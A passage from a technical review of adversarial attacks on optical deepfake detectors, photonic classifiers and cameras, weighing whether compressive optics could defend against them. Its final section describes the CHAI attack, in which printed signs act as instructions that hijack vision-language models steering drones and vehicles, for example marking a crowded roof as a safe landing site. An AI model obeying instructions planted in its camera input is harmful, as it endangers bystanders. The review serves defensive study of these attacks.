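The designers had adapted the detector to Veo 3 by briefly training it on 50 of that model's videos. On DeepSpeak, the two plates raised specificity by about 24 points and lowered sensitivity by about 2, so they mainly reduced false alarms. Infobae's *Universidad crea un procesador óptico que detecta videos falsos hechos con IA* (2026), which covers the version published in the journal *eLight*, puts the gain in accuracy at about 6.8 points instead of 11.

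The Celeb-DF results are less precise than the 21,000 tests suggest, because the tests used 105 real and 105 fake videos, each sampled 100 times. With 105 real videos, the 95% margin of error on the specificity is about ±4 points. The preprint's margin of ±0.62 points on the accuracy measures only the variation among the 15 positions on the SLM.

The optics also reduce the whole system's energy use by only about 13% to 17%. Ghapandar Kashani and colleagues estimate that the optical part uses 1.4 to 4.1 millijoules per video, compared with 37.4 for a digital replacement of similar accuracy. (Spider's Web's *Nowy detektor fałszywych filmów. Trafia z potężną skutecznością* (2026) gives 30.4 instead of 37.4.) But both versions also need the same digital encoder, which uses 178 millijoules. Halving the encoder's energy would increase the percentage saved, but it lowered specificity by about 11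 points. According to Spider's Web, a 10-megapixel SLM could handle about 120 videos at once, and the digital stage would then limit the speed.

### The adversarial tests

Ghapandar Kashani and colleagues simulated ten attackers who knew neither the weights of the digital encoder nor the details of the optics. Each attacker had some of the Celeb-DF training videos and used PGD to create a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every frame of every video, to fool a substitute detector based on Xception, a standard image network. The L∞ limits on the perturbations were 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

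They applied these patterns to versions with K = 0, 1 and 2 and to a fully digital version with the same encoder. Robustness improved as K increased. Compared with the digital version, the detector with diffractive layers had 10% to 25% higher specificity and 5% to 12% higher accuracy under attack. The main text gives only these ranges, and a supplementary figure shows the results for each limit. At the largest limit, the K = 2 version also did better than the K = 0 version, which is the only one anyone has built.

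The ranges suggest that the diffractive layers don't help much against forgers. If the test contains equal numbers of real and fake videos, as the Celeb-DF test did, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A gain of 10 to 25 points in specificity alone would then raise accuracy by 5 to 12.5 points. The reported gain is almost exactly that, so sensitivity probably hardly changed. Under attack, the detector with diffractive layers raised fewer false alarms than the digital one but seems to have missed about as many fakes.

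The attack's goal also differed from a forger's. A single pattern was optimised to make fake videos look real and real videos look fake. These aims conflict, because a pattern that pushes every video towards "fake" helps with the second but hurts the first. A forger would optimise the pattern on fake videos only, and could make a separate one for each video.

Ordinary noise may be a more serious problem. Sensitivity stayed above 95% with random noise of standard deviation up to 0.05 (presumably on a scale where white is 1), but fell below 50% with stronger noise. Someone who knows nothing about the detector could therefore get many fakes past it by making them grainy. The grain would be visible, but many real videos are grainy too. JPEG compression did much less harm, and all three measures stayed above about 93% at most quality levels.

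An attacker could also use noise more carefully. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gives AI-generated images realistic camera noise, which they lack because no camera took them. The UCLA preprint appeared two months before *ISPCloak*, so it does not test this attack.

### What the hardware hides

Ghapandar Kashani and colleagues attribute the extra robustness to the physical concealment of the parameters. But the attackers didn't know the digital version's parameters either, so something else must explain the difference. One possibility is that the digital version resembles Xception more closely, since both use convolutional layers throughout, and perturbations tend to transfer better between similar networks.

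In the preprint's tests, one kind of transferred perturbation did less damage to the simulated K = 2 version of the detector than to its digital counterpart. No attack used the detector's own gradients or repeated queries, so the tests don't show how either version would do against an attacker who knows the detector or can try out videos on it. Diario UNO's *Científicos crean un sistema que detecta utilizando luz videos hechos con IA* nevertheless credits the design with natural protection against white-box attacks. The preprint supports this only with the argument that diffractive layers are hard to measure.

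That argument doesn't apply to the detector they built. With K = 0 there are no plates to measure, and standard formulas describe how light crosses empty space. The attacker would still need to know the distances and the positions of the detectors, but not very precisely. In the misalignment tests, shifting components by up to 2 millimetres along the beam changed performance by less than 0.05%, and sideways shifts of up to about 0.1 millimetres did little harm. A simulation with errors of that size should therefore be accurate enough for an attack.

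The case for concealment is stronger when the detector has plates. Ghapandar Kashani and colleagues say that a white-box attacker would have to measure each plate's delays at the finest scale that light can resolve, which they call a major metrology challenge. But an attacker who has the hardware could instead fit a simulation to the detector's readings for known patterns, as with LightOn's unit. This would take much more data, because each video uses up to about 135,000 SLM pixels, compared with 512 inputs for LightOn's unit, though nobody has shown how much more.

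The plates' delays also exist in digital form, unlike the parameters of LightOn's scattering material. The designers need them to train the system and manufacture the plates, and the preprint describes a "digital twin" that runs the whole detector in software. Anyone who steals those files can run PGD through the twin without access to the hardware. The designers could do the same to test their detector, then try the resulting patterns on the physical version.

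An attacker with only the encoder's weights could perturb a fake video until its phase pattern nearly matches a real video's, as in the attack on the digital layers before LightOn's unit. Adding plates would not prevent this. Choosing frames at random makes the attack harder, but an attacker can average over many choices.

Query attacks would be fast for anyone who has the device. The SLM in the experiment showed 60 patterns a second, each with 15 videos, so an attacker could run 900 tests a second if the encoder can keep up. At that rate, the 15,000 queries that Cappelli and colleagues allowed in their black-box tests would take about 17 seconds. Without the device, a forger could upload slightly different versions of a video to a platform and see which it accepts, though the platform could limit the number of uploads.

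### Optical networks as targets

The interferometer classifier that Jiao and colleagues fooled in 2022 correctly labelled 91.3% of unaltered handwritten digits and 83.5% of unaltered clothing pictures.

Their method shows how little the attacker has to calculate. It weighs the change in the two classes' scores against a penalty of twice the squared size of the perturbation δ. Write w_k for the weights of the right class and w_l for those of the wrong class. Setting the slope to zero gives

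δ = (w_l − w_k)/4

Except where pixels reach the limits of black or white, the perturbation depends only on the two classes and not on the image, so an attacker can calculate it once and use it on every image with the same pair of classes. Jiao and colleagues say their analysis also applies to other optical systems that multiply an image by a matrix, such as a single-layer diffractive classifier.

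The UCLA detector measures the squared amplitude of the light, so the best perturbation changes from one pattern to the next, but the gradient is still easy to compute. In the two-pixel example, the score is 4cos φ, where φ is the phase difference between the pixels, and its slope is −4sin φ. At 80 degrees, the score is +0.69 and the label is "fake". The slope is negative, so the attacker increases φ, and at 100 degrees the score is −0.69 and the label is "real".

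Attacks on a photonic chip's stored weights are a different problem, because the attacker changes the weights and leaves the input image the same. Many such chips keep their weights in ordinary electronic memory. *The Unlikely Hero* gives the example of a 4-bit weight of −3, stored as 1101. Flipping the first bit gives 0101, or +5. A few tens of such flips in well-chosen weights can ruin a network's accuracy.

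The paper's defence stores the most sensitive weights in a code where every bit counts equally, so that one flip changes the weight by only one step. It also detects altered weights and resets them. This kept accuracy close to normal with less than 3% extra memory, but it wouldn't stop an adversarial image, which works even when the network's weights are correct. Bit flips couldn't affect the UCLA detector's plates, which store no bits, but they could alter its encoder's weights.

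## Physical attacks that pass through the optics

Many attackers change the light before or while a camera records it, unlike someone who uploads a deepfake, and an optical defence has its best chance against these attacks. Researchers have demonstrated several of them on real hardware, but nobody seems to have tried them on a compressive camera, so any claim about how one would respond is an inference from how it works.

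The shape of the perturbation matters most, because sparse recovery removes faint, scattered changes but keeps those made of the same patterns as the picture.

### A modulator under the attacker's control

Kim, Kim and Song (2021), in *Light Lies*, put a liquid-crystal spatial light modulator (SLM) inside a camera and used it to cause errors. The SLM is in the Fourier plane, where a lens has separated the light by spatial frequency, with broad changes in brightness near the centre and fine detail further out. The SLM delays each part of the light by a different amount before another lens forms the image. The attacker doesn't alter the object or the stored image, but needs control of the computer that drives the SLM.

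The attack looks for the pattern of delays φ that minimises

λ‖X_φ − X‖₂ − L(y, f(X_φ))

where X is the normal picture, X_φ is the altered one, and L is the classifier's loss for the true class y. The number λ sets how strongly visible changes count against a pattern. It starts high and falls until the classifier gets the picture wrong.

In a simulation with 1,000 photographs, patterns of delays made for each of three classifiers lowered their accuracy from between 84% and 90% to between 26% and 33%, and the changes to the pictures were hard to see. Random delays that altered the pictures about as much lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. Patterns made for one classifier left the others at least 78% accurate, so an attacker needs to know which classifier the camera uses.

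On the physical camera, the attack fooled both classifiers on all ten objects. Defocus and other common lens faults that degraded the pictures by a similar amount caused no errors in one classifier and one error in the other. Ten objects is a very small sample, and each object had its own pattern.

A filter would probably not help much here. The SLM can weaken or shift the frequencies already in the scene, but it can't add new ones. If the normal picture has a coefficient c at some frequency and the attack multiplies it by m, the perturbation at that frequency is (m − 1)·c, so strong frequencies can change a lot and weak ones only a little. Suppose a picture has coefficients of 100, 20 and 0.1, and the attack multiplies them by 0.98, 0.9 and 0.5. The changes are 2, 2 and 0.05. Sparse recovery that keeps the two large coefficients also keeps almost the whole perturbation. This fits the pictures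 from Kim and colleagues, where the changes followed the texture of the image and did not look like random noise.

Kim and colleagues mention the single-pixel defence of Kravets and colleagues as protection against attacks on digital images, and warn that any system with an SLM is open to their kind of attack. Unlike an ordinary camera, a single-pixel camera has an SLM. Its mirrors switch light on and off in the image plane, so the *Light Lies* patterns would not work on it directly. But an attacker who controls the mirrors could show patterns Φ′ while the recovery program still assumes Φ. This would add an error of (Φ′ − Φ)s to the readings for a scene s.

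### Light projected onto the object

Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, used an ordinary projector to change how objects look. They call the method OPAD. The main difficulty is that the object alters the pattern. A bright red shirt, for example, already has such a strong red signal that extra light changes it little. OPAD therefore models the picture that the camera takes as

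g = V·M(f) + b

where f is the pattern sent to the projector, M is the projector's uneven response to brightness, V describes how each point of the surface changes the colours, and b is the background light. The attack then runs PGD on the picture g, but allows only changes that the projector can produce on that surface.

Of 64 projected-light attacks on four objects, each meant to produce a particular wrong class, 31 succeeded (48%). The results depended heavily on the surface. All 16 attacks on a cardigan worked, compared with eight on a basketball, four on a mug and three on a teddy bear. In another test, 10 of 15 attacks on a book worked, while an earlier method that corrected colours only for the picture as a whole succeeded three times. Outdoors, projected light made a classifier label a metal stop sign as a speed limit of 30.

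The projected pattern is visible. Gnanasambandam and colleagues say this is unavoidable, because the light has to be strong enough to make up for losses at the projector and the surface.

The light is part of the scene before it reaches the camera, so it passes through any modulator inside. Its pattern is also coarse, because the attack on the four objects used the same gradient for each block of 8 × 8 pixels. If the blocks had independent random values, a filter that kept the lowest 5% of frequencies would keep about 80% of the pattern's energy (0.9 of its norm), but only 5% of the energy of pixel-by-pixel noise (0.22 of its norm). Real OPAD patterns aren't random, so these figures only indicate the rough size of the difference.

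A filter might still stop attacks that barely work. The classifiers' average confidence in the wrong class was between 48% and 85% for the cardigan but at most 22% for the teddy bear, so even a slightly weaker pattern might fail on the bear. Attackers could then include the filter in their model, as they already do with the projector and the surface.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues suggest controlling the lighting around the object as a different defence. If the object's important features are already close to the brightest level the camera can record, extra light can't change them much. They also suggest constantly lighting the object with fixed patterns, but they tested neither idea.

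### Scratches on the lens

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on programs that estimate distances from a single picture. Some driving systems use such programs. A scratch on the lens or its protective cover scatters light from a headlight or a bright reflection into a long streak. If the streak falls across a vehicle, the program may misjudge its distance. Without a bright light there is no streak, and the scratch looks like normal wear.

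The attacker needs access to the camera only once, while it is parked or unattended, and can't adjust the scratches afterwards. The attacker has only four numbers to choose, the angle and position of each of two scratches, and finds them by trying different values on a copy of the depth program, without using gradients.

On recorded driving scenes, the attack made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away, depending on the program and the attacker's goal. Random scratches changed the average estimate by less than 8%. Programs that draw three-dimensional boxes around detected vehicles were harder to mislead, with shifts of at most 8.5%.

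He and colleagues then engraved the scratches on real camera covers and filmed a car driving towards the camera. In the strongest case, one program estimated a distance of about 26 metres with the scratched cover, compared with about 20 metres from an identical camera with a clean cover. With the car's lights off at night, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by less than 2%, so the streak of light caused the errors rather than the cover.

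This study comes closest to testing filtering directly. He and colleagues processed the pictures with ordinary image software before estimating depth. The table shows how much of one attack remained after this processing, for night scenes in which the attacker wanted vehicles to appear farther away.

| Processing before the depth program | Shift caused by the attack |
|---|---|
| None | +23.0% |
| Noise removal (NAFNet) | +22.2% |
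| Low-light enhancement (Zero-DCE) | +22.6% |
| Low-light enhancement (Retinexformer) | +15.9% |
| Contrast enhancement (CLAHE) | +16.9% |
| Flare removal (Flare7K++) | +21.5% |
| Flare removal (MFDNet) | +19.6% |

Noise removal is the most similar to sparse recovery, since both remove fine texture that ordinary pictures rarely contain. It reduced the shift by less than 5%. Contrast enhancement helped more in this test, but it strengthened the opposite attack, which makes vehicles look closer, from −32.4% to −37.8%. Flare removal worked better by day, when it left 30% to 45% of the shift, but MFDNet also removed real headlights from the pictures.

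NAFNet is a neural network that processes finished pictures, so a compressive camera could behave differently. But sparse recovery tends to keep features like the streak, which is broad, smooth and much brighter than its surroundings. Fewer measurements might blur the streak, but would also blur the outlines and shading that the program needs to estimate distance.

He and colleagues also trained the depth program on pictures with simulated scratches, then designed new scratches to attack the retrained version. At night these still caused shifts of +20.2% and −33.5%, compared with +23.0% and −32.4% before the training. Adding a second camera did not prevent the attack either. When they scratched the cover of one camera in a stereo pair, the system reported that a surface 21 metres away was two metres away.

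The position of a scratch would matter in a single-pixel camera. A scratch in front of the mirrors adds a streak to the image they sample. A scratch on the lens behind the mirrors should do much less harm, because that lens only gathers light for the detector.

### Laser pulses and a rolling shutter

Many digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another. Stein, Hazan and Stern (2025), in *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, used this to attack a laptop camera. A very short laser pulse overwhelms only the rows that the camera is exposing at that moment, which leaves a bright stripe across the picture. An attacker can time several pulses to produce a pattern of stripes that misleads the classifier.

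The attacker doesn't know when each picture starts, so the stripes may appear higher or lower than planned. To allow for this, the attacker optimises the pattern over all possible starting times, a method called expectation over transformation. People see only the average brightness of the pulses, which can be too low to notice from well to the side of the beam.

The attack fooled the classifier in 85% of 254 trials. With longer pulses it succeeded about 98% of the time, but people can notice those pulses from a wider range of angles. All the physical trials used one coffee mug in a dark room. Stein and colleagues also simulated attacks on other objects, but the physical success rate in daylight or at a distance is unknown.

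In the paper's model, each pulse produced a stripe about 37 rows high, so four pulses could cover up to a fifth of a picture with 720 rows. In a picture of 28 × 28 pixels, stripes across the full width need at most 28 of the 784 DCT coefficients, and some of those coefficients are large because the stripes are so bright. A compressive program working on the finished picture would therefore probably keep the stripes. It might do better to detect the overexposed rows and fill them in from their surroundings, although it could only estimate the missing detail.

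A single-pixel camera has no rows, so the pulses would not produce stripes. A pulse would instead add light to whichever reading the camera was taking, and a few spoiled readings out of thousands should be easy to discard.

A steady laser beam might do more harm. In the best case for the defender, the lens focuses the beam on a single mirror. Whenever that mirror is on, the beam reaches the camera's only detector and may overwhelm it. With random patterns, the beam would spoil about half the readings, each of which contains information about the whole picture. An ordinary camera might lose only the area around the laser spot.

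The remaining readings might still be enough to recover a picture, but the filtering would be weaker. The 65,536-pixel camera in the earlier example takes a quarter as many readings as pixels. Losing half of those readings would raise the surviving norm of a random perturbation from 0.32 to 0.45 of the original.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Phones and security cameras often merge several exposures of different lengths. Short exposures record detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. This high dynamic range (HDR) method assumes the light stays the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke that assumption by pointing a pulsed lamp at the camera. The exposures receive different amounts of the lamp's light, so the merged picture can come out too dark, too bright or full of glare. Their attacker doesn't know how the camera merges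 the exposures and doesn't exactly synchronise the pulses with the camera.

Compared with a steady lamp that was equally bright at the camera, the pulsed lamp made 50.0% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro at least 80% darker. It darkened 33.7% of frames from a Wyze Battery Cam Pro, a security camera, by at least as much. Three other cameras produced brighter pictures under the pulsed lamp.

Comparing the pulsed lamp with a steady one exaggerates the darkening that someone watching the video would see. In one example from the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 with the steady lamp and 9.0 with the pulsed lamp, so the pulses made the picture about 20% darker than it was with no lamp. Even so, the pulses made the Wyze camera switch on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials, while steady and randomly flashing light never did.

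Merging exposures is probably not the only cause. With HDR off, 27% of a camera's frames still lost at least half their brightness, although only 1% became extremely dark.

Domeke and colleagues also tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, in a parked car. It normally displayed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object was in the way, but under the pulsed light it displayed neither. A traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, but a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter. They did not examine whether the software failed to detect any of these objects. The attack works mainly in the dark, and in simulated daylight it changed the brightness by less than about 8%.

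This attack interferes with the measurement itself, without aiming for a particular label or adding a faint pattern that a filter could remove. It could be a serious problem for a single-pixel camera. An HDR camera needs steady light for a few exposures, while the single-pixel camera in the earlier example needs it for 16,384 readings over 0.82 seconds. An attacker who doesn't know the mirror patterns couldn't choose the error, so the attack would probably add noise across the whole picture. That could hide an object, but it would be an unreliable way to make a classifier label a cat as a dog.

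A second detector for the "off" mirrors lets the computer divide out a flicker that affects the whole scene. Division alone doesn't remove the light from a lamp pointed at the camera, which appears as a bright spot in one place. Suppose each detector normally receives 50 units of light, so the main detector's correct share is half, and a pulse from the lamp adds another 50 units at a single mirror. The main detector's share rises to two thirds (100 of 150 units) if that mirror is on and falls to one third (50 of 150) if it is off. To correct this, the computer would have to find the spot and subtract the extra 50 units from the detector that received them.

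Domeke and colleagues propose discarding any exposure that doesn't fit with the others. They simulated this with three exposures, of which only the longest was affected. The method identified the affected exposure in all 756 cases and reduced the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%.

Because a single-pixel camera takes so many readings, it could discard bad ones with less loss of protection. If it dropped a tenth of its 16,384 readings, the surviving part of a random perturbation would rise only from 0.32 to 0.34. Discarding readings would work only if the pulses affected a small share of them and the affected readings stood out from the rest.

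### Printed instructions

Some experimental robots and cars decide what to do using vision-language models, which interpret both pictures and text. In *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) misdirected such models with printed signs. The attacker puts a sign where the camera will record it, and the model treats the words as an instruction.

The wording of a sign is often not enough to mislead a model. DriveLM, a driving model, correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that read "Proceed", but went ahead when the same word appeared in different colours. The CHAI attack therefore searches for both the text and its appearance, including colour, font, size and position. It tests each sign on several pictures of a scene so that the sign also works on pictures the attacker has never seen. The attacker can query the model and knows its standing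 instructions, but not its weights.

Burbano and colleagues report attack success rates of 81.8% on DriveLM and up to 95.5% on CloudTrack, a system that helps drones find and follow objects. On a real robotic vehicle, the best rates were at least 87%.

In a simulated emergency landing, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and a sign on the crowded roof marked it as safe. The paper's introduction gives the highest success rate as 72.8%. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for the landing test, and 92% for a version in which the simulation ran continuously as the drone responded. The 68.1% figure may come from a different version of the paper or a different set of pictures.

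No optical filter is likely to stop this attack without making the camera less useful. The sign is an ordinary object with large, high-contrast letters, and sparse recovery is supposed to preserve such things. Lowering the resolution until the text became illegible would also make the vehicle miss genuine road signs, including temporary ones. Burbano and colleagues report that their signs work in bad weather, so moderate loss of image quality doesn't seem to be enough to stop the attack.

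A single-pixel camera with one detector and no colour filters records only shades of grey, so it would remove colour, which is part of what the attacker has optimised. Some signs might then fail, as the first "Proceed" sign did. But the attacker could run the same search with grey pictures, and the words would still be readable.

Secret optics would not help either, because the camera must still give the model a legible picture, whatever key it uses. The Decoder lists defences that work on the text instead: filters that check any writing in a picture before the model responds, training that stops the model from following arbitrary text, and a way to verify that an instruction is genuine.
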